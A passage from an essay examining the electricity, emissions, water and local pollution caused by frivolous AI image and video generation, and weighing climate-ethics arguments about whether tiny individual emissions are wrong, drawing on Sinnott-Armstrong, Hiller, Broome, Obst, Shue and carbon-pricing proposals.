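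The larger problem is the figure for energy per image. Kausar and colleagues tested neural style transfer, a 2016 technique that repeatedly adjusts a picture until it resembles an example, rather than a modern image generator. They ran it on laptops and phones. A 1024 by 1024 pixel image took 48 minutes on a laptop with a GPU and about three hours on a mid-range phone. They settled on 139 Wh per image, then added 20% for data-centre overhead, which a laptop does not have. ChatGPT made its pictures with a different kind of model, running on accelerators in data centres.

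Bertazzini and colleagues' highest median for an open image model is 4.08 Wh, one thirty-fourth of the 139 Wh. The G-TRACE paper itself lists 10 Wh for DALL-E 2 and 15 Wh for Stable Diffusion. Its breakdown by platform uses 62.5 Wh per post and adds up to 1,519 MWh, about a third of the headline total. The sensitivity test varied the energy from 120 to 250 Wh per image, so even its lowest value was far above the measurements for current models.

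If each image took about 0.63 to 7.2 Wh, the range used for the medieval king, the same count of 25.8 million would put the trend's electricity use between 16 and 185 MWh. On the average American grid, that would emit 6 to 71 tonnes of CO2. To reach the published total of 4,309 MWh, even at 7.2 Wh per image, people would have had to generate about 600 million images. They may have done so, since only a fraction of attempts reach social media, but hashtag counts are not enough to confirm it. Even the published total is less than a thousandth of 1% of the electricity data centres use in a year.

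### The sum beside the total

Text use is the easiest to add up because OpenAI has published a count of ChatGPT prompts. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, multiplies that count, 2.5 billion a day, by Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt to get 600 MWh a day. He compares a year of this to the household electricity of a small city. It equals the electricity Britain generates in a year for about 50,000 people.

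However, multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries understates the total. At Oviedo and colleagues' average of 0.73 Wh per ordinary query, ChatGPT's text queries would use about 1,800 MWh a day.

| Use | Electricity per year (GWh) | Share of 485 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| All specialised AI video | 477–1,161 | 0.10–0.24% |
| ChatGPT text, all purposes | 219–666 | 0.05–0.14% |
| One kept picture a week for 900 million people | 117–1,357 | 0.02–0.28% |
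| Sum | 813–3,184 | 0.17–0.66% |

The sum leaves out other companies' chatbots and heavy reasoning. If one ChatGPT query in ten were a long reasoning task, text alone would use about 1.6 TWh. But the table also includes many non-trivial uses, such as homework, office emails and advertising. The percentages are shares of the energy used by all data centres, including those that handle banking, films and email, and would be higher as shares of the energy used by AI-focused data centres.

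IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17%, which works out at about 70 TWh. The highest total in the table is less than 5% of that increase, so electricity use by the world's data centres would have grown almost as fast if everyone had given up AI memes, caricatures and joke clips.

### How requests turn into buildings

A service needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and the ones left idle at other times still draw power. According to Coignion and colleagues, the average rate of video generation was 62% of the peak rate at Sora and 46% at HeyGen. Their figures imply that about 28,000 chips could generate the world's AI videos if requests arrived evenly, but at 63% utilisation, the services need about 45,000. Training takes another 27,000 or so.

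On these figures, a video takes 125 seconds of a chip's time. Someone who makes one a week uses 1.8 chip-hours a year, and a chip at 63% utilisation works about 5,500 hours a year, so one chip can serve roughly 3,000 such users. Timing also matters, because a request at four in the morning can run on an otherwise idle chip, while a craze that everyone joins on the same afternoon raises peak demand.

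In the short run, a company cannot add chips to meet a craze, so OpenAI responded to the demand for Ghibli pictures by limiting requests. A data centre takes two to three years to build, and power lines and plants take longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Companies must therefore build for the demand they expect, and expectations differ widely. The IEA's projections include alternative cases for faster adoption, greater efficiency and tighter bottlenecks.

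Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely data centres, and the IEA expected a further 75% rise in 2026. Kauf (2026) notes in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, that this spending exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. The companies are investing to train new models and sell services to businesses as well as to serve the public. This year's caricatures can affect construction mainly by changing what a company expects to need in 2028 or 2029.

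While chips are scarce, an extra joke video may displace some other computation instead of causing anyone to build more. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chip packaging, according to Epoch AI figures that Coignion and colleagues cite. Scarcity also means that ending a trivial service does not necessarily save electricity. OpenAI could have given Sora's chips to another product the day after Sora closed.

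Greater efficiency can also increase demand. Suppose people make 100 pictures at 2 Wh each, using 200 Wh in all. If a new model halves the energy per picture, the same 100 pictures use 100 Wh. If people make 150 pictures because the tool is faster or cheaper, they use 150 Wh, and the rebound effect cancels half the saving. If they make more than 200, total energy use rises, which is Jevons' paradox.

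The growth in data-centre electricity use is consistent with a rebound. Enlit World, reporting on the IEA's findings, says that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Together these figures would imply about 15 times as many tasks, or heavier ones. But only the growth caused by efficiency counts as a rebound. More people would have tried AI in 2025 even without the efficiency gains, and no study has separated the two causes for memes or joke clips. Coignion and colleagues leave the rebound out of their scenarios for lack of data.

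### Does casual use drive the expansion?

Innes accepts that a single text prompt emits a negligible amount of CO2, a fraction of a gram, but he argues that the combined emissions are not negligible. He worries about a couple of billion people each sending about a hundred prompts a day. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, they would use 17.5 TWh a year, or 3.6% of the 2025 total. ChatGPT's actual traffic is far lower, at about three prompts a day per weekly user.

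The University of Southampton tells its students and staff that individual use and the expectation that AI is always available lead companies to need more data centres. In the campaign report *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) says that, according to studies, most of AI's climate impact is expected to come from consumer tools such as Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. Trivial uses could still account for a tiny share of that impact, since people also use these tools to write reports and software.

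Others argue that an individual's use matters little. Masley suggests that people worry about chatbots because the total is noticeable, and forget how many users share it. In *Contextualising AI assistants' environmental impact*, Taylor-Watt separates individual use from the growth of infrastructure, and thinks people can object to reckless building and fossil-fuel power without worrying about their own prompts. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* likewise calls individual queries a rounding error and focuses on future growth. The newsletter Interrupted Thoughts adds that a few people giving up chatbots will not affect investment, and that they would still use data centres whenever they went online.

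In a passage Taylor-Watt quotes, Masley goes further and says that AI's energy demand would not noticeably change "even if everyone stopped using all AI chatbots". That may be nearly right for the electricity ChatGPT uses today to generate text, but it is much less convincing for data-centre construction. Companies and their lenders are betting that very large numbers of people will use AI for years. If everyone stopped, many of the planned buildings would not be needed.

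Trivial use is a small part of that bet, but it may matter more than its electricity use suggests. Someone who opens ChatGPT only to make a caricature still counts as one of its 900 million weekly users, and might later pay for a subscription or use it at work. Sora's closure shows that popularity does not guarantee expansion. The electricity that trivial use consumes directly is small, but its indirect effect on how much companies build is unknown, because none of these writers has evidence of how a company weighs memes in that decision.

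Both camps ask more of companies than of users. In *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact* (2025), Innes urges readers to demand accountability from developers. Sam Gilbert, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, wants more openness about the climate impact of developing models. If companies also disclosed how much computing goes to entertainment, that would settle much of this disagreement.

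### Who lives with the effects

A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming wherever it comes from, but a turbine's exhaust affects whoever lives downwind. Meghan Busse distinguishes these two kinds of impact in an interview on a podcast that KQED distributes. A tiny share of a global total doesn't show how badly one neighbourhood is affected. The IEA expects data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but to account for almost half of the growth in American demand by then and more than half of the growth in Japan's.

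Memphis is the clearest case of local residents bearing the effects. The spike in nitrogen dioxide near xAI's gas turbines is good evidence that they breathed dirtier air, though showing how many fell ill would require health records.

Someone who makes joke clips with Grok Imagine is using xAI's own service, the largest in the video study. She is more closely connected to that pollution than someone who makes caricatures with ChatGPT, because she supports the company that ran the turbines. But xAI could have generated her clip at another site, and no published record shows where it was made. She can't tell whether her clip polluted the air in Memphis, only that it added a little to the demand on a company with a documented local harm.

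The same difficulty applies to water. Nearly two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, according to research cited by Coignion and colleagues. They estimate that all AI video uses 343 million litres of on-site water a year, or about 48 millilitres per clip. That is only a few tablespoons, but a town with a drought and a large data centre would care about the centre's total use rather than the average per clip.

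A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of what households pay covers fixed costs such as power lines. For example, a utility with $100 million of yearly fixed costs and sales of 1 TWh would need to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre bought another 0.25 TWh and needed no new lines or plants, this charge would fall to 8 cents for everyone. If it needed new lines and plants that cost $50 million a year, and the utility spread that cost evenly across all sales, the charge would rise to 12 cents. Regulators can prevent the increase by making the data centre pay for the new lines and plants.

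Ostrovsky reports that electricity prices rose less between 2020 and 2025 in several American states with many data centres. This is consistent with data centres keeping prices down, but does not show that they did. Developers may have chosen places with plentiful cheap power, and prices there might have risen even less without the data centres. A state average can also hide a local increase, and those five years may be a poor guide to a period of much faster growth.

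Disputes over particular places tend to mix these effects together. Writing for Greenpeace in *The energy and environmental impact of AI and how it undermines democracy*, Leman points to pollution in New Jersey and economic threats in Ireland. In *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, O'Malley (2026) objects that some of the newspaper's claims about data centres are "not exactly wrong" but lack important context. A site's total water or electricity use means little unless it is compared with the local supply and with other large users nearby.

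Alexander and Grunewald (2026), in *Why we need a "kill-switch" for Shrimp Jesus*, propose a remedy for trivial use itself. The title refers to a genre of surreal AI pictures on Facebook, and Alexander wants a way to switch such memes off during a heatwave. Londoners had been advised all summer to take shorter showers while developers planned more data centres around them. Memes are a sensible thing to interrupt because delaying them by a couple of days does little harm. The relief would be modest, though. Coignion and colleagues put the peak power demand of all specialised AI video at about 131 megawatts worldwide, including training, while the IEA's total implies that data centres draw an average of 55,000 megawatts. A switch would help London only if companies were generating the memes there.

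## Can a use be wrong if its own effect is almost nothing?

The emissions from making one AI picture probably do some harm, but the expected harm amounts to a fraction of a cent, too little to make the picture wrong by itself. Someone who makes energy-intensive video clips every day for a year could do tens of dollars of harm to other people. Some philosophers think it is wrong to take part in a harmful practice even if one person's part makes no difference. Their arguments apply to AI memes, but equally to television and video games.

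### A Sunday drive for fun

Philosophers debated this question about driving long before people made caricatures with AI. In his 2005 essay *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday afternoon just for pleasure. He accepted that climate change is a grave problem, that governments must deal with it and that staying at home might be morally better. But he denied that the driver has an obligation to stay at home, and he examined the principles that might create one.

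The most obvious principle is that we should not harm others. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that a Sunday drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, because climate change would happen without the drive and the drive would not cause it if nobody else emitted anything. He thought such an act could still cause harm if it was unusual or if the person intended the harm. We say a match caused a fire, not the oxygen, because oxygen is always there. But the Sunday driver does something ordinary and wants only a pleasant afternoon. Sinnott-Armstrong compared him to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is about to flood.

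He also denied that an act is wrong just because it ought to be illegal. Someone who thinks petrol taxes should be higher has no duty to send the government a cheque. In his view, people should work to change the law and can still enjoy their Sunday drives in the meantime.

Someone who makes a caricature of her boss is in a similar position. She wants amusement and intends no harm, and hundreds of millions of people use the same tools. But her emissions are far smaller. A 25-mile drive in a gas guzzler emits 14.1 kilograms of CO2e, according to Avram Hiller's *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*. On the average American grid, a kept picture emits about 1 gram at the middle estimate of 2.5 Wh and 11 grams at the high estimate of 29 Wh. The drive therefore produces the same emissions as 1,300 to 15,000 kept pictures.

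She is also further from the emissions. The driver burns the petrol himself and can be sure of his 14 kilograms of CO2. She sends a request to a company whose chips draw power from a grid, where another company may burn a little more gas. If chips are scarce, her request may only displace someone else's. Her gram of CO2 is an average over outcomes she cannot check, but that doesn't make the average any smaller.

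### Does a tiny emission do any harm?

Hiller answers Sinnott-Armstrong with expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. He starts from the philosopher John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. If Nolt is right, Hiller calculates, each kilogram of CO2e causes 0.43 person-hours of serious harm. The Sunday drive then causes about six hours of serious harm, which Hiller compares to ruining a stranger's afternoon. This is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining someone's life. At the same rate, the 11-gram picture causes 17 seconds of serious harm, equivalent to a 1 in 127 million chance of ruining a life.

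Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, a list of his papers with summaries, also holds that each person's emissions certainly do expected harm. He tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. If those emissions are 15 tonnes a year for 80 years, each kilogram shortens other people's lives by between 13 seconds and 3 minutes in total. Hiller's figure is 26 minutes, but it includes suffering as well as death.

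Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, reject this approach. They argue that climate harm is emergent, meaning it belongs to a large quantity of gas and not to its parts. A single molecule of oil isn't slightly slimy, and plucking one hair doesn't make anyone slightly bald. Likewise, they say, one drive does not cause a small part of a flood.

The blog post *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) argues that a single addition can still change what a large group does. It takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so adding one to a cluster of 274 makes a difference. Whether an engine fails or a river bursts its banks is a physical fact, not a question of how to apply a vague word like "bald". If a large enough quantity of gas causes such an event and a small enough quantity doesn't, some addition in between must make the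 difference, or at least raise the probability of the event.

In a threshold version of the argument, most emissions change nothing but a rare one triggers a large change. Suppose that $950 million of damage occurred each time another five million tonnes of CO2 entered the air, with no damage in between. Almost every picture would then be harmless, but since nobody would know how close the next threshold was, a picture that emitted 11 grams would have about a 1 in 450 billion chance of crossing it. Multiplying that chance by $950 million gives an expected damage of 0.2 cents, the same as if damage had risen smoothly with emissions.

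Budolfson objects that other people are constantly emitting, so if one person held back, someone else would cross the threshold at almost the same moment. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong add that a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter morally. At 28.4 billion tonnes a year, an older figure that Hiller quotes, the world emits 11 grams in 12 billionths of a second, so the delay would be that short. But if a disaster harmed a billion people and the picture brought it forward by that long, the extra harm would total 12 person-seconds, close to the 17 seconds from Hiller's rate. Some harm therefore remains even if the timing objection is right, though it is spread too thinly for anyone to notice.

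Philosophers also disagree about whether unnoticeable harms add up. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which 1,000 torturers each turn a dial once. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together they cause severe pain. Vance concludes that no individual torturer causes any harm, because he thinks pain nobody can feel is a contradiction. Parfit thought imperceptible harms were possible. Vance avoids that idea, but he has to explain how a thousand harmless turns cause severe pain.

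Broome also argues that small emissions have large effects, because the atmosphere is chaotic. A Sunday drive will eventually change where and when typhoons form, and therefore which people die. Good and bad results are about equally likely, but the added CO2 makes the average result slightly worse. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that this reasoning would also condemn breathing and playing the clarinet, and that staying at home changes the weather too.

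Neither objection seems strong. Breathing out returns carbon that plants recently took from the air, so it adds roughly nothing to the total. Bakshi says Broome can't use this reply because Broome cares only about expected harm, but expected harm depends on how much carbon an act adds. Staying at home does alter the weather, but it doesn't add the extra CO2 that makes the weather worse on average. Hiller and Broome have the better case, because if more CO2 means more damage, a person who adds some should expect to do a little damage.

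### The price of a picture

Economists call the damage from one extra tonne of CO2 the social cost of carbon. Broome explains in *The focus on emissions* that any figure for it can only be very rough. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 revision gave a central estimate of $190 per tonne for emissions in 2020, with alternatives of $120 and $340 depending on how heavily one discounts future harm. The $190 estimate lost its official backing in January 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order that disbanded the working group behind the government's shared estimates and told the agency to consider dropping the measure from federal decisions.

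At that price, a gram of CO2e costs about 0.019 cents. The AI rows below count only electricity, on the average American grid.

| Use | CO2e | Cost at $190 per tonne | Harm at Hiller's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept picture, 2.5 Wh | 1 g | 0.02 cents | 1.5 seconds |
| Kept picture, 29 Wh | 11 g | 0.2 cents | 17 seconds |
| Average AI clip, 67 Wh | 26 g | 0.5 cents | 40 seconds |
| Kept clip, four attempts with a demanding model, 2,900 Wh | 1.1 kg | 21 cents | 29 minutes |
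| 25-mile Sunday drive | 14.1 kg | $2.70 | 6 hours |

The last two columns don't fit together well, because they imply that an hour of serious harm is worth only 44 cents. Nolt's estimate may be too high or the price too low. On Broome's estimates, $190 per tonne equals $4 to $52 for each hour of life lost. Broome also criticises the agency for valuing lives by what people would pay to protect them, without adjusting for poor people's lesser ability to pay. But even if the true social cost were ten times the $190 figure, the 11-gram picture would cost about 2 cents.

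Over a year, a heavy user who keeps ten pictures a day would emit between 3.5 and 41 kilograms, at a cost of $0.67 to $7.70. Someone who keeps one clip a day from the most demanding model would emit about 407 kilograms, as much as 29 Sunday drives, at a cost of $77. The yearly cost would be similar, about $75, for the hobbyist who reported making more than 5,000 pictures a night, if a graphics card like the one Utz and DiPaola tested ran for eight hours every night.

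If the harm is real but valued at 0.2 cents, even mild amusement probably outweighs it. However, someone other than the user bears the harm. Broome regards rich people's emissions as an injustice for this reason, and thinks that people can meet their duty by offsetting their emissions, which means paying for an equal cut elsewhere. On that view, the woman with the caricature can keep making pictures, but she should offset up to 11 grams of emissions for each one.

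A cost can be negligible for each user and still matter to a regulator. At $190 per tonne, the yearly emissions that Coignion and colleagues estimate for all specialised AI video cost a third of a cent per clip but $24 million in total.

Hiller's *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* proposes a rule of thumb for when people may ignore a small risk, since nobody can think about every one. If a person is reasonably ignoring one consideration, she may ignore others that are no more important. Someone who gives no thought to leaving the television on for a few minutes can therefore ignore the electricity for a picture too. Hiller doesn't think this lets people ignore their emissions in general. A driver who crosses the United States can't excuse the trip by treating it as a series of short, harmless drives between towns. By the same reasoning, someone who makes a demanding clip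 every day should consider the $77 for the year and not just the 21 cents for today's clip.

### Wrong without making a difference

Vance thinks luxury emissions are wrong even if they do no harm. He imagines four people pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, though three would be strong enough. They only want some light exercise. A jogger sees that his help will make no difference and joins in, also for the exercise. The jogger clearly acts wrongly, although he neither changes the outcome nor intends it.

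From such cases Vance derives a principle with four conditions. An act is wrong, unless something outweighs this, if:

- it makes a person a member of a group whose activity causes harm,
- the harm is severe,
- the person intends or foresees it, and
- refraining would not cost the person much.

Sinnott-Armstrong had rejected a simpler version of this principle with the example of an airport where so many people are talking that some passengers miss their flights. It doesn't seem wrong for one more person to say, "I wish everyone would be quiet." Vance replies that the example seems innocent because the stakes are low. He then imagines that a courier carrying a kidney for transplant will miss her flight and the patient will die, and that staff have handed out leaflets warning the crowd about the noise. In that case, he thinks it is wrong to add to the noise.

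Whether the principle covers a caricature depends on which group its maker has joined. If the group is everyone who emits greenhouse gases, the harm is severe and making the picture is wrong under the principle. So is spending an hour on a games console, which uses more electricity. If the group is people who make AI pictures for fun, their combined emissions are small, and it is much less clear that the harm counts as severe. Vance allows the duty to weaken when the harm is milder or less certain, but not when a person's contribution is smaller. His four conditions apply equally to a gram and a tonne of emissions, although most people would want a principle that distinguishes between them.

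Complicity can also depend on what people mean to do together. No single stab was necessary or sufficient to kill Julius Caesar, but Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong hold each senator who stabbed him responsible because the senators conspired and each intended his death. People who post caricatures have no such shared plan.

Universalisation means considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that it would be disastrous if nobody had children, but this doesn't make it wrong for one person to have none. Someone who accepts the test could still make the occasional picture, because if 900 million people each kept one a week, they would use at most 0.28% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. But if the same 900 million people each kept a clip from the most demanding model every day, they would use about 950 TWh a year, as much as the IEA has projected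 for all the world's data centres in 2030.

Virtue ethics concerns what a habit shows about a person's character. Sinnott-Armstrong sees no vice in a drive that harms nobody, but he and Kingston accept that it may be "optimal or virtuous to refrain" (quoted in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’*, 2018). Vance suggests that people have some duty to develop tastes that pollute less. That duty fits someone who makes thousands of pictures a night better than someone who makes one for a friend's birthday. The philosopher Obst makes a related argument that frivolous emissions are wrong, in which case a picture's purpose matters as well as the amount it emits.

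### Should a university restrict students' use?

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) reports that more than 27% of leading American research universities discourage or heavily restrict generative AI. He examines whether a single university has a moral duty to do this because of AI's energy use, the treatment of workers and the risks to privacy. He leaves aside whether a student who uses AI does wrong.

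He first considers arguments that the university makes a difference. Companies train models for the whole world, so one university's ban would not stop a training run. He calls the university's contribution to climate change "effectively zero", even on Broome's expected-harm view. Water might be an exception, because students' requests could affect local water use, but a ban might only lead students to use AI in secret. He thinks a permissive policy at Harvard or MIT might spread to other universities, but one at a less prestigious university would not.

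The point about training is sound, but each request still uses electricity. Suppose a university has 30,000 students who each send ten text prompts a day. At Oviedo and colleagues' average of 0.73 Wh per prompt, those prompts would use 80 megawatt-hours a year. On the average American grid, that would cause 31 tonnes of carbon emissions, which would cost about $5,800 at $190 per tonne. This is a small amount for a university, but not zero. De Fine Licht also relies on Tomlinson and colleagues' comparison of AI with human work, but that comparison counts people's everyday emissions, which would continue anyway.

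He replies to the complicity arguments that the wrongs are not essential to AI. Companies could pay workers fairly and use clean power, and a tool built on an open model is further removed from the original wrongdoing. He argues that the result of universalising a policy depends on how one describes it, since a university could allow AI while pressing companies for better standards. He adds that a consistent ban on benefiting from harmful supply chains would rule out computers, whose minerals often come from destructive mines. A university could hardly function without computers, so he takes this as a sign that the argument proves too much.

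These replies work less well for caricatures. A university that bans AI may put its students at a disadvantage, so it has competing duties, whereas someone who skips a meme gives up very little. She can also refuse to use a harmful supply chain for something frivolous and still keep her laptop for work. But she would then have to give up other frivolous uses of the laptop too, or explain why AI is different.

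De Fine Licht sees more promise in joint action. AI companies want universities as customers and their graduates as employees, so a group of universities could press for cleaner power and better working conditions, and he thinks the universities may have a duty to try.

### Can someone use AI without supporting the industry?

Bowman also distinguishes between individual use and the industry. He argues that the climate effect of one person's use is too uncertain to create an obligation, and that one person has no effect on whether companies build data centres. But he thinks the resource complaint is right about the industry, which builds one data centre after another, sometimes runs them on carbon-intensive generators and takes scarce water from people who need it. He concludes that people have a duty to deny the industry power, but not necessarily to avoid its models.

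Bowman's own ethics make the first half of this argument hard to sustain. He refuses to weigh harms against pleasures, and he considers any action that causes harm unethical, "no matter how small" the harm. He therefore can't justify 0.2 cents of damage by the pleasure of a good joke, as someone who weighs the two could, so he has to rely on uncertainty. But rising emissions are a foreseeable result of using more electricity on a grid that burns gas, even if nobody can say whom they will hurt.

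The second half depends on his premise that using a model, or even paying for a subscription, gives the industry no support. He points out that most of the industry's money comes from investors and lenders, not customers, and that many subscriptions appear to lose money. He claims that the industry would keep all its present power even if everyone boycotted it.

That might be true for a few months, while the companies still had cash and chips. But a worldwide boycott would remove the future customers that investors are betting on. Companies also advertise their usage, as xAI did with its count of Grok Imagine clips. Even a free user who costs a company money can help it raise more.

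Bowman partly accepts this in a later addition to his essay. He calls it "a pretty compelling argument" that usage data may support further investment, and says this may be why he instinctively boycotts AI products. Under his rule about small harms, that effect could make ordinary use unethical after all. It matters much less to someone who weighs costs and benefits, because one person adds very little to the total usage a company can report. Nobody has measured how much one more user affects investment, so the indirect harm could be larger or smaller than the 0.2 cents.

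Bowman has no qualms about models that run on a person's own computer. People can use them without paying an AI company a subscription fee or sending it any usage data. With the most efficient open model, making four versions of the caricature would cause others less than a hundredth of a cent in climate damage. Local models therefore avoid most of the complaint about resources and most of the argument about AI companies' power, though artists could still object to how the developer obtained its training data.

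## Does it matter that the purpose is only fun?

A frivolous purpose doesn't make a picture's emissions more harmful, but it may mean there is less benefit to justify them. One argument in climate ethics concludes that people have a duty to avoid causing emissions without good reason. That duty applies more clearly to leaving a light on in an empty room than to making a meme, because the meme amuses someone. A rival view from economics is that people should pay for the harm their emissions cause and then use energy as they like. For an AI picture, they would pay at most about a fifth of a cent.

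### A duty that comes from having no good reason

Obst, writing in the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, tries to explain why philosophers with very different theories so often condemn pointless emissions. His argument has three premises:

1. If someone has a significant moral reason to do something, and no sufficiently weighty moral reason not to, she has an obligation to do it.
2. People have significant moral reasons to cut their emissions.
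3. They could make some of those cuts at almost no cost to themselves.

It follows that some emissions are wrong. Obst uses "obligation" to mean only that the act isn't morally optional. He leaves open how serious a breach is and whether others may blame someone for it.

He calls the first premise the weighing principle. It explains why a passer-by must save a drowning child even if it means muddying her clothes. It also implies that a merely convenient or enjoyable option can be rational and still be wrong. Some philosophers reject this because it seems to leave little room for acts that are good but go beyond duty.

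Obst doesn't rest the second premise on any one theory. Expected harm, fairness, good character, complicity and the example a person sets could each supply a reason to emit less, and he needs only one of them to succeed. He adds that we praise people who go to great lengths to shrink their footprint, which would make little sense if they had no significant reason to do it. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong grant that there is some reason to skip a joyride but deny that it amounts to a requirement. Under the weighing principle, a significant reason becomes a requirement when nothing weighty opposes it.

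Obst's easy cases for the third premise include leaving a light on in an empty room, running the tap while brushing your teeth and using one disposable cup after another. Sinnott-Armstrong's Sunday drive is another. Obst warns that a habit can be easy to give up and still have a large total effect. He cites a finding that Christmas lights in the United States used more electricity than all of El Salvador.

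### Weighing a meme

Making an AI picture that someone keeps uses about 2.5 to 29 Wh, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for between 15 minutes and almost three hours. The picture amuses its maker and perhaps her friends, while a bulb left on in an empty room benefits nobody. Obst allows that significant pleasure and social benefits can count as moral reasons, but warns that people tend to give their own pleasure too much weight. Even so, a laugh with a friend probably outweighs the small harm done by using this much energy.

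His argument also has a gap when emissions are this small. The second premise says that people have significant reasons to cut their emissions in general, but the weighing principle requires a significant reason against the particular act. Obst thinks the reasons should weigh more when emissions are especially high. They should therefore weigh less when emissions are tiny, and a gram or so of CO2 may not provide a significant reason at all.

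Obst distrusts appeals to smallness because people make them at every scale. Montana argued in court that the climate would be no different if the state stopped producing CO2. Some philosophers said much the same about a proposal to hold one of their three annual conferences online. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such appeals, but it doesn't make a small emission any larger. A state emits vastly more than someone making a caricature, and we can take that into account when applying the weighing principle.

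The harder cases arise because ordinary life connects people to so many harms, from plastic waste to forced labour at sea. Finding out which purchases do harm takes research, and breaking a habit takes constant attention. Obst doesn't think this effort excuses pointless harm that a person already knows about, but he thinks it should make us slow to condemn others, since an outsider can rarely judge a single act well. A pattern of conduct is easier to judge, and someone who never gives anything up, even when she would lose nothing by it, is either selfish or thoughtless.

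On this view, making one caricature is almost no evidence about a person's character. Hobbyists who run scripts to make thousands of pictures a day are a better target for criticism, especially if they never look at most of the pictures.

Obst also offers a check against self-serving reasoning. Someone who decides that a relative's funeral justifies a flight across the country should find a work trip harder to justify, and a holiday harder still. If every flight passes, she is probably fooling herself. Similarly, a kept clip from the most demanding video model uses at least 100 times as much electricity as a kept picture, so a reason that justifies the picture may not justify the clip. When giving something up would be too much to ask, Obst wants people to consider alternatives. With AI images there is usually one, such as a smaller model, fewer attempts or a still picture in place of a video.

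### Necessities and luxuries

The political philosopher Henry Shue proposed the best-known way of ranking emissions by purpose. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), he separated emissions that people need for survival or a decent life from those that are "inessential or even frivolous". New Statesman (2008) illustrated the difference with an African farmer feeding his family and an American dermatologist travelling to Las Vegas for the weekend. The farmer has a much stronger claim to his emissions, even if both men emit the same amount.

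Shue was writing about an international climate treaty and asked how to share emissions and the costs of climate change fairly. According to his later article *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, he devised the distinction to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. He feared that cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets polluters trade permits, would price them out of energy. If a farmer can pay at most $20 for a permit to emit a tonne and a tourist will pay $200, the tourist gets the permit and the farmer goes without fuel. Shue thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries.

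The distinction was therefore meant for sharing burdens between rich and poor. It gives a reason to cut luxuries first, but it does not show that every luxury is wrong.

Philosophers have since applied it to individuals, partly because they can't draw the line they want by appealing to harm alone. Vance points out that if joyriding is wrong simply because it emits harmful CO2, then so is cooking dinner. Anyone who wants to forbid joyriding but permit cooking dinner has to consider what each is for.

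Burkett (2025), in *Playing Games with Climate Change*, asks whether video games meet a vital need or are a luxury. He argues that vital needs go beyond food and warmth to include education and perhaps friendships and meaningful hobbies. He cites a Japanese study that found gaming reduced psychological distress and improved life satisfaction, so it might be a vital need for some people. But a vital need justifies only the emissions of the least carbon-intensive way to meet it. Producing a physical copy of a game emits about 312 grams of CO2e and a download about 3 grams, so he would count the other 309 grams as a luxury. By the same reasoning, even if joking with friends is a vital need, a captioned template would often meet it with less electricity than an AI picture.

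The answer then depends on who draws up the list of needs. Burkett observes in *On Cruise Ships and Vital Needs* (2026) that if each person decides for herself, someone could declare a weekly flight to Paris vital. If the list includes only what everyone needs, it may leave out higher education, since most Americans manage without a degree. In *On Cruise Ships and Vital Needs [Part 2]* (2026), he tries describing needs broadly as a compromise, such as the education a person requires for the life she wants. He admits that this approach also requires limits, or a couple who want 15 children could count all the resulting emissions as necessary. Such a list could plausibly include "having fun with friends", but not "making AI caricatures".

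A caricature is therefore probably a luxury, though a very small one. Burkett calculates that the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 2°C is 49.6 tonnes of CO2 per person. At 11 grams each, a picture a week for 50 years would use 29 kilograms, or 0.06% of one person's share. A weekly clip from the most demanding model would use almost 6%.

### Pay for the harm, then do as you like

Environmental economics offers a case for not ranking purposes at all. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) describes the standard proposal, a tax equal to the damage done by one more unit of pollution. Each buyer then has to weigh her own benefit against the harm to others, and nobody needs to ask why she wants the electricity. The underlying idea, which economists call consumer sovereignty, is that people's own preferences determine what counts as a benefit.

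At $190 per tonne of CO2, the tax would be about 7.3 cents per kilowatt-hour on the average American grid. That comes to at most 0.2 cents for a kept picture and 21 cents for a kept clip from the most demanding video model. A company could absorb the tax on the picture, but it might start charging for the clip or look for a more efficient model. The tax would discourage the most energy-intensive uses without anyone deciding whether a cat cartoon is worth less than a sales brochure.

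Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* (2026) proposes a carbon tax on data centres, with penalties for American companies that use untaxed ones abroad. Its main example is a hypothetical machine that prevents all cancer in the United States but needs 100 terawatt-hours of electricity. It argues that the machine would be worth building despite the added emissions, and that other valuable uses of electricity, including AI, can also justify some extra warming. But it concedes that much of the harm from that warming would fall on people in the tropics, who may get little of the benefit.

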